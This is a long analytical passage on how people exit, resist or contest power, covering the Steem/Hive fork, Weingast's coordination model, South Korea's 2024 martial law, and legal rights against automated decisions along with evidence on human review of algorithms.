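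On 2 March three exchanges, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, locked up tokens their customers had deposited and used them to vote for Sun's candidates, who replaced all 20 witnesses and unfroze his tokens. Customers protested and the exchanges withdrew their votes, but they could not return all the deposits at once because locked tokens are released in 13 weekly instalments. The old witnesses won back some seats, and for a while neither side had enough seats to change the software.

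On 20 March the opponents launched a new network called Hive. Steem's software was open and its ledger public, so they copied both. Each user received as many Hive tokens as they had Steem tokens, and kept their old posts and followers. The organisers left out Sun's holding and the accounts of some people who had voted for his witnesses. In May the witnesses who now ran Steem confiscated tokens worth about 5 million dollars from 64 accounts, many of which belonged to people who had helped create Hive.

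The users could not take the Steemit website or its name with them or make readers follow them, and they had to persuade exchanges to trade the new token. *SoK* counts the affair as a victory for Sun because he gained control of the protocol. But he lost many of the programmers and writers who had made it worth buying.

Power was already fairly concentrated in the old network. *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (2019) found that the witnesses rarely changed and that a few large holders might control their seats. Hive kept the same basic election rules, though it later added a 30-day wait before newly locked tokens could be used to vote. Users also relied on another small group to leave the old network, because a few organisers decided whose tokens to leave out.

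### Where leaving is costly or impossible

A state's territory cannot be copied like a ledger, so emigrants have to find another state that will admit them, and they may leave behind a house, a profession and elderly parents. Someone who depends on a benefits agency has even less choice. If the only agency that pays unemployment benefit wrongly says that a claimant owes it money, that person can give up the benefit and go without food, or keep claiming and appeal.

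A user can delete an account on a dominant platform in a minute but loses touch with everyone who stays. Suppose Nora has 200 contacts on a messaging service, values staying in touch with each at 2 dollars a year, and would also lose old photographs worth 30 dollars. If she left by herself, she would lose 430 dollars' worth in the first year. If all her contacts moved with her, she would lose only the photographs, but none of them wants to move first.

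Data portability, the right to take a copy of one's data elsewhere, lets Nora keep her photographs and reduces her cost to 400. Interoperability, which lets users of one service communicate with users of another, could save her the other 400. The European Union has given people a right to data portability since 2018. Its Digital Markets Act also requires WhatsApp to connect with rival services that ask. The first two connected in Europe in November 2025, but both were small, and users have to switch the feature on. Signal, a larger rival, declined to connect because it did not want to weaken its privacy protections.

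Telephone numbers provide better evidence, since many countries have long required phone companies to let customers keep their number when they switch. American mobile customers gained this right in November 2003. The economist Minjung Park estimated that prices then fell by about 1% for people who made few calls and by about 7% for those who made the most. But in Hong Kong, Mengze Shi, Jeongwen Chiang and Byong-Duk Rhee found that the same right helped the larger companies, because calls within one network were cheaper and customers who could move freely chose the networks most people already used. Portability reduces what a company can charge its customers, but it can leave the market more concentrated if they switch to the largest companies.

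Users' objections can carry more weight even if only some of them leave. When WhatsApp announced new privacy terms in January 2021, its rival Telegram said it had gained 25 million users in three days. WhatsApp postponed the terms from February to May and explained them at length. But most users stayed because most of their friends did, and WhatsApp went on to introduce the terms.

### Why a ruler can wrong one group at a time

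People who cannot leave a state may still be able to stop its ruler by refusing to cooperate, but like Nora, each of them hesitates to act alone. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast models the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a ruler takes 3 from any group he wrongs, and a group loses 1 by resisting. If groups A and B both resist, the ruler falls and each group loses only that 1, but one group cannot bring him down alone. The table shows what each group gains or loses.

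| Who resists | Ruler wrongs only A (A, B) | Ruler wrongs both (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −3, 0 | −3, −3 |
| Only A | −4, 0 | −4, −3 |
| Only B | −3, −1 | −3, −4 |
| Both | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |

A ruler who wrongs both groups, A and B, is in some danger, because each will resist if it expects the other to. If the ruler wrongs only A, B loses 1 unit of payoff by helping A resist and nothing by standing aside. A knows this, so it does not resist either, and the ruler is safe.

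B's decision changes if it thinks about the future. Suppose A will defend B later only if B defends A now, and a ruler who knows this leaves both groups alone. By standing aside, B saves 1 today but loses 3 if the ruler later turns on it. B should therefore resist if it thinks the chance of being targeted later is above one in three.

Weingast's main historical example is England in the 1680s. The crown, with Tory support, attacked the Whigs' hold on local government. When James II turned on the Tories as well, leaders of both parties invited William of Orange to invade, and James fled. The Bill of Rights of 1689 then listed things that no later king could do, such as raising taxes without Parliament's consent.

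A list of specific forbidden acts helps because groups otherwise disagree about what counts as abuse. Suppose a constitution forbids only "abuse of power", and each of five groups has an independent 70% chance of regarding a given act as abuse. The chance that all five do is 17%. If the constitution instead forbids a third term, and each group has a 98% chance of recognising one, the chance that all five do is 90%. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue more generally that people who enforce law without relying on a central authority need a shared, public way to classify conduct as lawful or unlawful.

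A ruler can prevent this kind of cooperation by giving one side part of what he takes from the other. If he takes 3 from A and gives B 1, he keeps 2, and B loses income by resisting. *The logic of commitment*, a book chapter on the rule of law, argues that law tends to last longer where it treats people equally. Weingast's reasoning implies that a group with legal privileges has less to gain from defending everyone else's rights.

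Surveillance makes resistance more dangerous. If the police can identify everyone who takes part, and the harm each group expects from resisting rises from 1 to 4, even two groups that the ruler has wronged will stay quiet, because resisting would spare each of them a loss of only 3. Censors can also keep people from finding out that others would join them. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors left much harsh criticism of the government online but removed posts that might lead to collective action, including some that supported the government.

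Weingast's model treats each group as a single player, so it leaves out Olson's problem of how a million people within one group get each other to act. It also barely covers the soldiers and officials who carry out a ruler's orders. *Consolidated Democracy, Constitutional Stability, and the Rule of Law* (Naqvi, Neumärker and Pech, 2018) argues that officials have reason to refuse unlawful orders if they expect a later, law-abiding government not to honour its predecessor's unlawful acts. Suppose a president offers an officer a promotion worth 5 for an unlawful arrest that carries personal risks worth 2. If the officer thinks the president has a 30% chance of staying in power, and a successor would cancel the promotion, its expected value is only 1.5. That is less than the risks, so the officer should refuse.

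### South Korea, 3 December 2024

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, faced an opposition majority in the National Assembly. Shortly before 10.30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, he declared martial law on television, saying that he had to root out "anti-state forces". A decree banned the activities of parties, local councils and the Assembly itself. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of all the Assembly's members demand it, so the decree also banned the vote that could force Yoon to do so.

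Police sealed off the Assembly while soldiers arrived by helicopter and broke windows to get inside. Before enough members had arrived to vote, Yoon ordered commanders to "break down the doors and drag out the people inside", according to *Full text* (2025), Korea Pro's translation of the Constitutional Court's later ruling. Citizens gathered outside, and some members climbed the walls. Staff piled office furniture against the doors, as ARY News' *Ex-South Korea leader Yoon gets life in prison for insurrection* (2026) recounts. The soldiers did not drag anyone out. At about 1 a.m. all 190 members who had reached the chamber, including some from Yoon's own party, voted to end martial law. Yoon lifted it at about 4.30.

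The Assembly's first attempt to impeach Yoon failed on 7 December because most of his party stayed away, but a second succeeded a week later. In early January his security service used barricades to block investigators who had come to arrest him, according to The Korea Herald's *[Breaking] Supreme Court upholds Yoon's 7-year sentence for obstructing arrest*. When the investigators returned on 15 January with far more police, most of the guards put up little resistance. On 4 April 2025 the Constitutional Court's eight justices unanimously removed him from office.

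The criminal trials have taken longer. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. The judge stressed that sending troops to the Assembly was the essence of the case, but took into account that the plan was not very elaborate and that there were signs of restraint in the use of force (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-President Yoon found guilty of leading insurrection, sentenced to life* (2026)). In July the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for resisting arrest, bypassing the cabinet and falsifying the martial law proclamation, which is his only final prison sentence (Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026)). In September a court sentenced five former commanders to between 9 and 18 years (The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026)).

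Some prosecutions have been less successful. 한 (2026), in *[12·3 계엄 2년] '내란 우두머리' 1심 무기징역 윤석열…한덕수는 파기환송*, reports that the Supreme Court sent the case of Han Duck-soo, Yoon's prime minister, back to the appeals court in November, ruling that prosecutors must strictly prove he aimed to subvert the constitution at the time of each act. A trial court acquitted Choo Kyung-ho, the ruling party's leader in the Assembly, whom prosecutors had accused of obstructing the vote. Yoon's appeal against his life sentence is due for judgment on 26 January 2027.

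### Which check stopped Yoon

*A Nightmare of Emergency Martial Law in South Korea* (Won) emphasises the Assembly's constitutional power to demand an end to martial law. *South Korea's Impeachment Tests* (Kwak, 2025) credits a combination of citizens who rushed to the Assembly building, hesitant troops, members who climbed in, and agreement across party lines. The Constitutional Court found that the Assembly could vote quickly only because the public resisted and the soldiers and police carried out their orders passively.

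The vote count supports the court. The Assembly has 300 members, so the motion needed 151 votes and received 190. If soldiers and police had kept out another 40 members, it would have failed. The troops' passivity was therefore probably necessary, and this check would disappear if AI replaced them. But without the constitutional rule, the soldiers' hesitation might only have produced a long standoff. Because of the rule, members and protesters knew where to go, and once the vote had passed, every officer knew that the president was legally bound to lift martial law.

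A vote may achieve little by itself, as in Peru in 1992. President Alberto Fujimori closed Congress with the army's help. Members of Congress met elsewhere, voted to remove him and swore in a vice president to replace him, but the army stayed loyal to Fujimori, most Peruvians approved of what he had done, and he remained in power until 2000.

South Korea's experience is weak evidence about how a better-prepared attempt would end. Yoon was unpopular and had planned badly, and most members of the Assembly could reach it within two hours. The country also had unusually strong memories of military rule, and Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea* notes that Koreans remembered martial law as an autocrat's tool. Courts had convicted the former dictator Chun Doo-hwan of insurrection in the 1990s, so officers knew that obeying could end in prison. No one can tell how many soldiers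 held back on principle and how many were confused or unwilling to hurt people in front of cameras. The five commanders' convictions suggest that refusal was more common among the troops than at the top.

It also mattered that most people could see there was no emergency. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court sentenced Yoon to 23 years, reduced from 30, for sending drones into North Korea to provoke an attack that would justify martial law, as The Korea Times reported in *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). If North Korea had fired back, soldiers and Assembly members would have had to judge within hours whether the danger was real, and many more of them might have obeyed.

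## How decisions are contested and corrected

Soldiers' reluctance helped to stop Yoon's martial law within hours, but removing him from office took four months and required an Assembly vote and a court ruling. Most misuse of power is much less visible than soldiers at a parliament. Someone whose welfare benefit is stopped by mistake has no crowd protesting on their behalf, so they need a person who is required to hear their complaint and has the power to reverse the decision.

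### Removing rulers without bloodshed

The philosopher Karl Popper asked how to organise institutions so that "bad or incompetent rulers can be prevented from doing too much damage", as quoted in NZ Skeptics' *Popper's Theory of Democracy* (2023). He thought political theorists since Plato had been wrong to concentrate on who should rule. In an essay for Der Spiegel (1987), he recognised only two forms of state, distinguished by whether the people can get rid of a government without bloodshed. On this view Denmark was a democracy although it had a monarch, and East Germany was not, although it called itself a democratic republic.

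The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* traces his politics to his view of science. Popper held that scientists can never prove a general theory true but can discover that it is false, so they should look for tests it might fail. A policy is also a guess about what will help. Even a wise and honest government will sometimes guess wrong, so it needs critics who can point out its mistakes and voters who can replace it.

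Elections do little to correct individual decisions, though, because hardly anyone changes their vote when a stranger loses his housing benefit. In the same essay, Popper complained that officials "can be held accountable only with difficulty, if at all".

The philosopher Philip Pettit explains why people under someone else's power should be able to object even when that power is used kindly. *Program for a Progressive Politics* (Pettit, 2009) discusses a rider who gives a horse free rein. The horse goes where it likes, but only while the rider lets it, and Pettit denies that people in this position are free. A tenant whose landlord could evict him on a whim has reason to flatter the landlord and keep quiet about the damp, however kind the landlord is. In 1997 Pettit called the alternative "freedom as non-domination", which means that nobody has the power to interfere in a person's life at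 will.

Every government interferes in people's lives, for instance by taxing them. In Pettit's view, it does not dominate them if they can effectively contest what it does, an arrangement he calls contestatory democracy. A taxpayer who disputes a bill may still lose, but she can demand an impartial hearing and an answer that would apply equally to anyone in her position.

A right to object gives the least protection to people who find it hardest to use. O'Shea, a philosopher at the University of York, argues that contestatory democracy gives people too small a role in decisions, and that this leaves people with mental disorders or cognitive disabilities worse off. Someone who cannot understand an official letter may not answer it in time. Institutions therefore also need advocates who can object on other people's behalf, and a way to find and correct mistakes that nobody has complained about.

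### What a challenge needs

Suppose a city stops paying Tomas's housing benefit because its software has confused him with another man of the same name, who has a well-paid job. To put this right, he needs several things:

- **Notice.** Tomas has to learn about the decision while he can still act on it.
- **Reasons.** "Income above the limit" gives him something to dispute, but "no longer eligible" does not.
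- **Evidence.** To prove that the wages belong to someone else, he has to see the record that the software matched to him.
- **A reviewer who can reverse the decision.** A clerk who can only read out what is on the screen is no use to him.
- **Suspension.** His rent is due next week and the appeal takes five months. Unless the city keeps paying in the meantime, he may win the appeal after losing his flat.
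- **Repair of the rule.** If the software matches people by name alone, the city has to fix it and recheck everyone else it matched that way.

Houston's school district gave teachers too little evidence to check their performance scores and no practical way to get errors corrected. It used a private company's software to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test scores, and it could dismiss teachers who scored badly. The company kept its code secret, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores. The district also warned that it would not correct a single teacher's score, because that would mean rerunning the analysis for the whole district and could change other teachers' scores. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers take their claim of unfair procedure to trial. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores the teachers could not check.

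### What a hearing is worth

Hearings cost money and delay decisions, so courts need some way to decide how much procedure is enough. The US Supreme Court set out its test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Officials had written to George Eldridge in 1972 to say that he was no longer disabled, and had stopped his benefit. He could reply in writing beforehand, but could get an oral hearing only afterwards. The Court weighed three things: how much the person stood to lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and what it would cost the government. In simplified form, a safeguard is worth having if

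Δe × V > C

where Δe is the reduction in the chance of a wrong decision, V is the harm a wrong decision does, and C is the cost of the safeguard per case. If a hearing costs 600 dollars and cuts the chance of error from 12% to 4%, it is worth holding when a wrong decision does more than 7,500 dollars of harm.

Eldridge lost. The majority thought that an oral hearing would add little because disability cases depended mostly on medical reports, and that a disabled worker in need could apply for welfare. Justice William Brennan pointed out in dissent that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, leaving the parents and children to sleep in one bed. At the time, a decision after a hearing took more than a year. If a family can lose its house in that year, V is much larger than the missed payments, and the majority seems to have underestimated it.

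Nobody in the case knew the error rate. The two sides cited reversal rates between 3.3% and 58.6% for the same system. The low figure was a share of all decisions, so it counted everyone who had not appealed as rightly refused. The high figure covered only people who had persisted through earlier stages of appeal, who probably had stronger cases than most. Citron's argument about software implies that a court applying the test also has to count everyone a fault affects, because fixing a program almost never looks worth the expense for a single claimant.

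### European rights against automated decisions

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorises. Under the first two exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Under the third, the authorising law must contain suitable safeguards, so a benefit claimant's protection depends partly on what the national parliament wrote into that law.

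An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve each result. The EU's Court of Justice limited this option in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the lender would be unable to explain the score and the agency would not have to. The ruling leaves open how strong the reliance must be.

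In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula does not count as one. It may be enough to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result, for example that they would have passed with two fewer late payments. If the company claims that the details are a trade secret, it must show them to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

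Workers have gone to court to get information about automated decisions and to challenge them. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a case in which six Uber drivers asked for information about matching, pricing and ratings, and a similar case brought by drivers for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam ordered both companies to disclose personal data and meaningful information about some of their automated decisions. Four other drivers challenged Uber for closing their accounts after its systems flagged them for fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found the review little more than symbolic.

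Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. It covers most of the systems listed as high-risk in Annex III, including those used to decide on public benefits, credit and jobs. As Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains, the organisation that uses the system owes the explanation, not its developer. The organisation has to describe the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right also applies when an official decides with advice from AI, because Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated. But it does not entitle anyone to a new decision.

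In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the act. The dates below come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

| Part of the AI Act | Date |
|---|---|
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026, unchanged |
| Requirements for high-risk systems in Annex III | 2 December 2027, previously 2 August 2026 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028, previously 2 August 2027 |
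| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The EU's reason for the delay was fair, since technical standards and national regulators were not ready. But the right to an explanation now starts 16 months before the rules that define high-risk systems and require developers to tell their customers how the systems work. An agency can therefore argue that it has no high-risk system yet, or that it cannot explain what its supplier has not disclosed. The act also exempts older systems until their design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 at the latest. On a plain reading, a benefits office that keeps its present software could avoid Article 86 until then, though the GDPR would still apply to it.

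The GDPR may change too. The European Commission has proposed turning Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions into a rule that sets out when automated decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, opposes this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). None of this is law yet, because talks will begin only once the European Parliament has its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*).

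Changes to the right of access could matter as much as changes to Article 22. In a study for the European Trade Union Institute, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec warn that the Commission's proposal could let an employer refuse an access request by arguing that the worker wanted evidence for a dispute. The member states' text looks narrower. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) gives the example of someone who sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. It is reasonable to refuse those requests, but not to refuse someone for wanting evidence, because people like the Uber drivers can hardly challenge a decision without it.

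### Whether human reviewers catch mistakes

Much of this law assumes that a human reviewer will notice when software is wrong. Ben Green examined 41 policies on government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. He also thought the policies did harm by making faulty tools look safe and letting agencies and suppliers blame the employee who approved the result. Under his proposal, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan before the agency adopted it.

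In experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether reviewers defer to algorithms and whether they favour advice that fits a stereotype. Participants saw a prediction of several teachers' performance and decided which teacher should not get a new contract. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904 people, had the same result and also varied the teachers' apparent ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow advice from either source when it fitted a stereotype.

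The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment neither deferred more to the algorithm nor used its advice selectively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, in which case that alertness may fade.

These results are less reassuring than they sound, because people who trusted an algorithm no more than an expert may still have trusted both too much. Participants also considered only one hypothetical case, whereas a caseworker may have 40 real ones and a manager who tracks how many she closes.

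Studies of language models have found more deference. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with diagnostic advice from GPT-4o. All the doctors had training in AI. For half of them, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors averaged 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for those given error-free advice. The trial was small, and GPT-4o is several generations behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but this gives reviewers less practice at catching them. If a system errs once in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who sees 20 cases a day will meet an error about once every 50 working days.

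Reviewers do better when they know something the system does not. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. But where people alone were better than the AI, the combination did better than either. This is a reason to prefer reviewers who can phone Tomas and ask where he works over those who only reread the software's summary.

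Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos reported in 2021 that people followed an AI's wrong advice less often when the system's design made them think first, for instance by having them decide before they saw the advice. Participants disliked these designs the most, so an agency that lets its staff choose the design will probably end up with a less effective one. An agency can also test its reviewers by adding files with known errors to the queue and counting how many they catch.

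### How few people appeal

Private insurers that run Medicare plans in the United States refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023, according to the health research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 82% of those they reviewed. For plans sold through the federal marketplace HealthCare.gov, people appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims that year, and insurers reversed 44% of the refusals people appealed.

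The 82% success rate among appeals cannot be applied to all refusals, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and a doctor may add a document that was missing from the first request. Nor does it follow that the 88% of patients who did not appeal were satisfied. Some were too ill to appeal, did not know they could, or paid for the treatment themselves. If even one in five of the unappealed refusals was wrong, more than 550,000 mistakes went uncorrected, compared with about 300,000 that were corrected on appeal.

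A low appeal rate can make mistakes profitable. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 100 treatments worth $1,000 each. At Medicare's rates of appeal and reversal, it will face about 12 appeals and lose about 10. It then pays for 10 treatments and keeps $90,000. To remove the gain, a regulator would have to fine it $9,000 for each reversal, on top of the cost of the treatment, or make it reopen the other 90 cases.

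### The cost of slow correction

If an agency makes 10,000 decisions a month and a software fault makes 5% of them wrong, it makes 500 errors a month. Over 24 months that adds up to 12,000 errors, compared with 1,000 if someone fixes the fault after two months. The table shows the same calculation for lower error rates.

| Error rate | Errors if fixed after 2 months | Errors if fixed after 24 months |
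|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| 2.5% | 500 | 6,000 |
| 1% | 200 | 2,400 |

A system that is wrong 5% of the time but is fixed after two months does less damage than one that is wrong 1% of the time for two years. If each makes 10,000 decisions a month, the first makes 1,000 errors and the second makes 2,400. The second would need an error rate of about 0.4% to make only 1,000 errors in that time. Agencies usually test a system's accuracy before they launch it, but often don't plan how quickly they could fix it afterwards.

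Individual appeals alone do not shorten the 24 months. If 12% of the 12,000 people appeal and 82% of those win, appeals correct about 1,200 decisions and leave about 10,800 wrong. Meanwhile, the software makes 500 new errors every month. An agency can even use appeals to protect a bad rule, by conceding each case before a higher court can judge the rule itself. Australia's welfare department rarely challenged tribunal rulings against Robodebt, which helped it avoid a court decision that would have bound it in every case.

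Appeals are much more useful if somebody compares them. In the example, people win about 49 appeals a month. If 25 hearing officers each decide about two of these, none of them has much reason to suspect a pattern. A clerk who recorded the reason for every reversal would see the pattern in the first month's results. The agency could then adopt a rule that after 20 reversals on the same ground in one month, it will suspend the part of the software responsible and reopen every decision based on it. This works only if hearings are quick, because during a five-month wait for the first rulings, the software would make another 2,500 errors before anyone could see the pattern. Independent audits can find faults that produce no appeals.

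A single case can correct a rule for everyone it affects if the court allows it. American officials used to refuse disability benefits to any child whose condition did not match or equal one on an official list, although adults could still get an individual assessment. In 1983 lawyers sued on behalf of a boy named Brian Zebley and all children in his situation. The Supreme Court ruled the practice unlawful in *Sullivan v. Zebley* (1990), and officials then had to offer new decisions to hundreds of thousands of children they had refused since 1980. Separate appeals would never have helped most of those families. But the case took almost seven years, so children who were twelve when it began were adults when it ended.

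### Whether more objections mean paralysis

Governments may find it hard to act if everyone can object to everything. The political scientist George Tsebelis argued in *Veto Players* (2002) that policy becomes harder to change as more bodies with different preferences have to agree to it. If five bodies each have an independent 80% chance of approving a reform, it passes 33% of the time. With ten bodies, that falls to 11%. The same bodies can also block the repair of a bad law. For example, the US president can veto a bill that would take back a power Congress had delegated.

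The people who object are not a fair sample either. Katherine Levine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer read the minutes of planning meetings in 97 Massachusetts towns and cities and found that over 60% of the people who commented on new housing opposed it and only about 15% supported it. Homeowners spoke far more often than their share of the population would suggest. Most of the families who would have lived in the new flats did not know that the meetings concerned them.

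Popper (1988), in *From the archives*, argued for a two-party system because he thought voters could dismiss a single governing party, whereas under proportional representation a party that lost votes might stay in office by joining a new coalition. Dividing power among many holders can therefore make it harder to remove any of them. His conclusion goes too far, since plenty of countries with coalition governments replace them peacefully, but he was right that voters need to know whom to blame.

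Much of the paralysis comes from requiring permission in advance. A government can instead act first and defend its decision against objections soon afterwards. South Korea's constitution let the president declare martial law at once and let the Assembly end it. England gives people six weeks to challenge most planning decisions in court, so a builder soon knows whether a case is coming. Sunset clauses end a power unless enough people want to keep it, which reduces the danger that vetoes will protect an old mistake.

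Some decisions cannot wait for review afterwards, because reversing them would come too late. In 1978 the legal scholar John Leubsdorf proposed that courts deciding whether to suspend an action should compare the irreparable harm that each side would suffer from a mistaken ruling. In a simple version, a court should suspend a decision when

p × H > (1 − p) × D

where p is the chance that the decision is wrong, H is the lasting harm if it takes effect wrongly, and D is the cost of delay if it is right.

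Suppose the city thinks there is a 10% chance it is wrong about Tomas. Losing his flat would do him lasting harm of 8,000, so the expected harm of stopping his benefit is 800. The benefit is 600 a month, and the city could not recover what it paid him while he waited. If the appeal takes five months, the city would pay him 3,000, with a 90% chance that he was not entitled to it. That expected loss of 2,700 is more than 800, so the city should stop paying. If the appeal takes one month, the expected loss is only 540, so the city should keep paying until the ruling. A faster review therefore makes it more affordable to protect people while they wait.

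The same reasoning supports reviewing irreversible acts in advance, such as deporting someone to a country where he may be killed or publishing the weights of a dangerous AI model. For most permits, fines and payments, H is small and a prompt review afterwards is enough.
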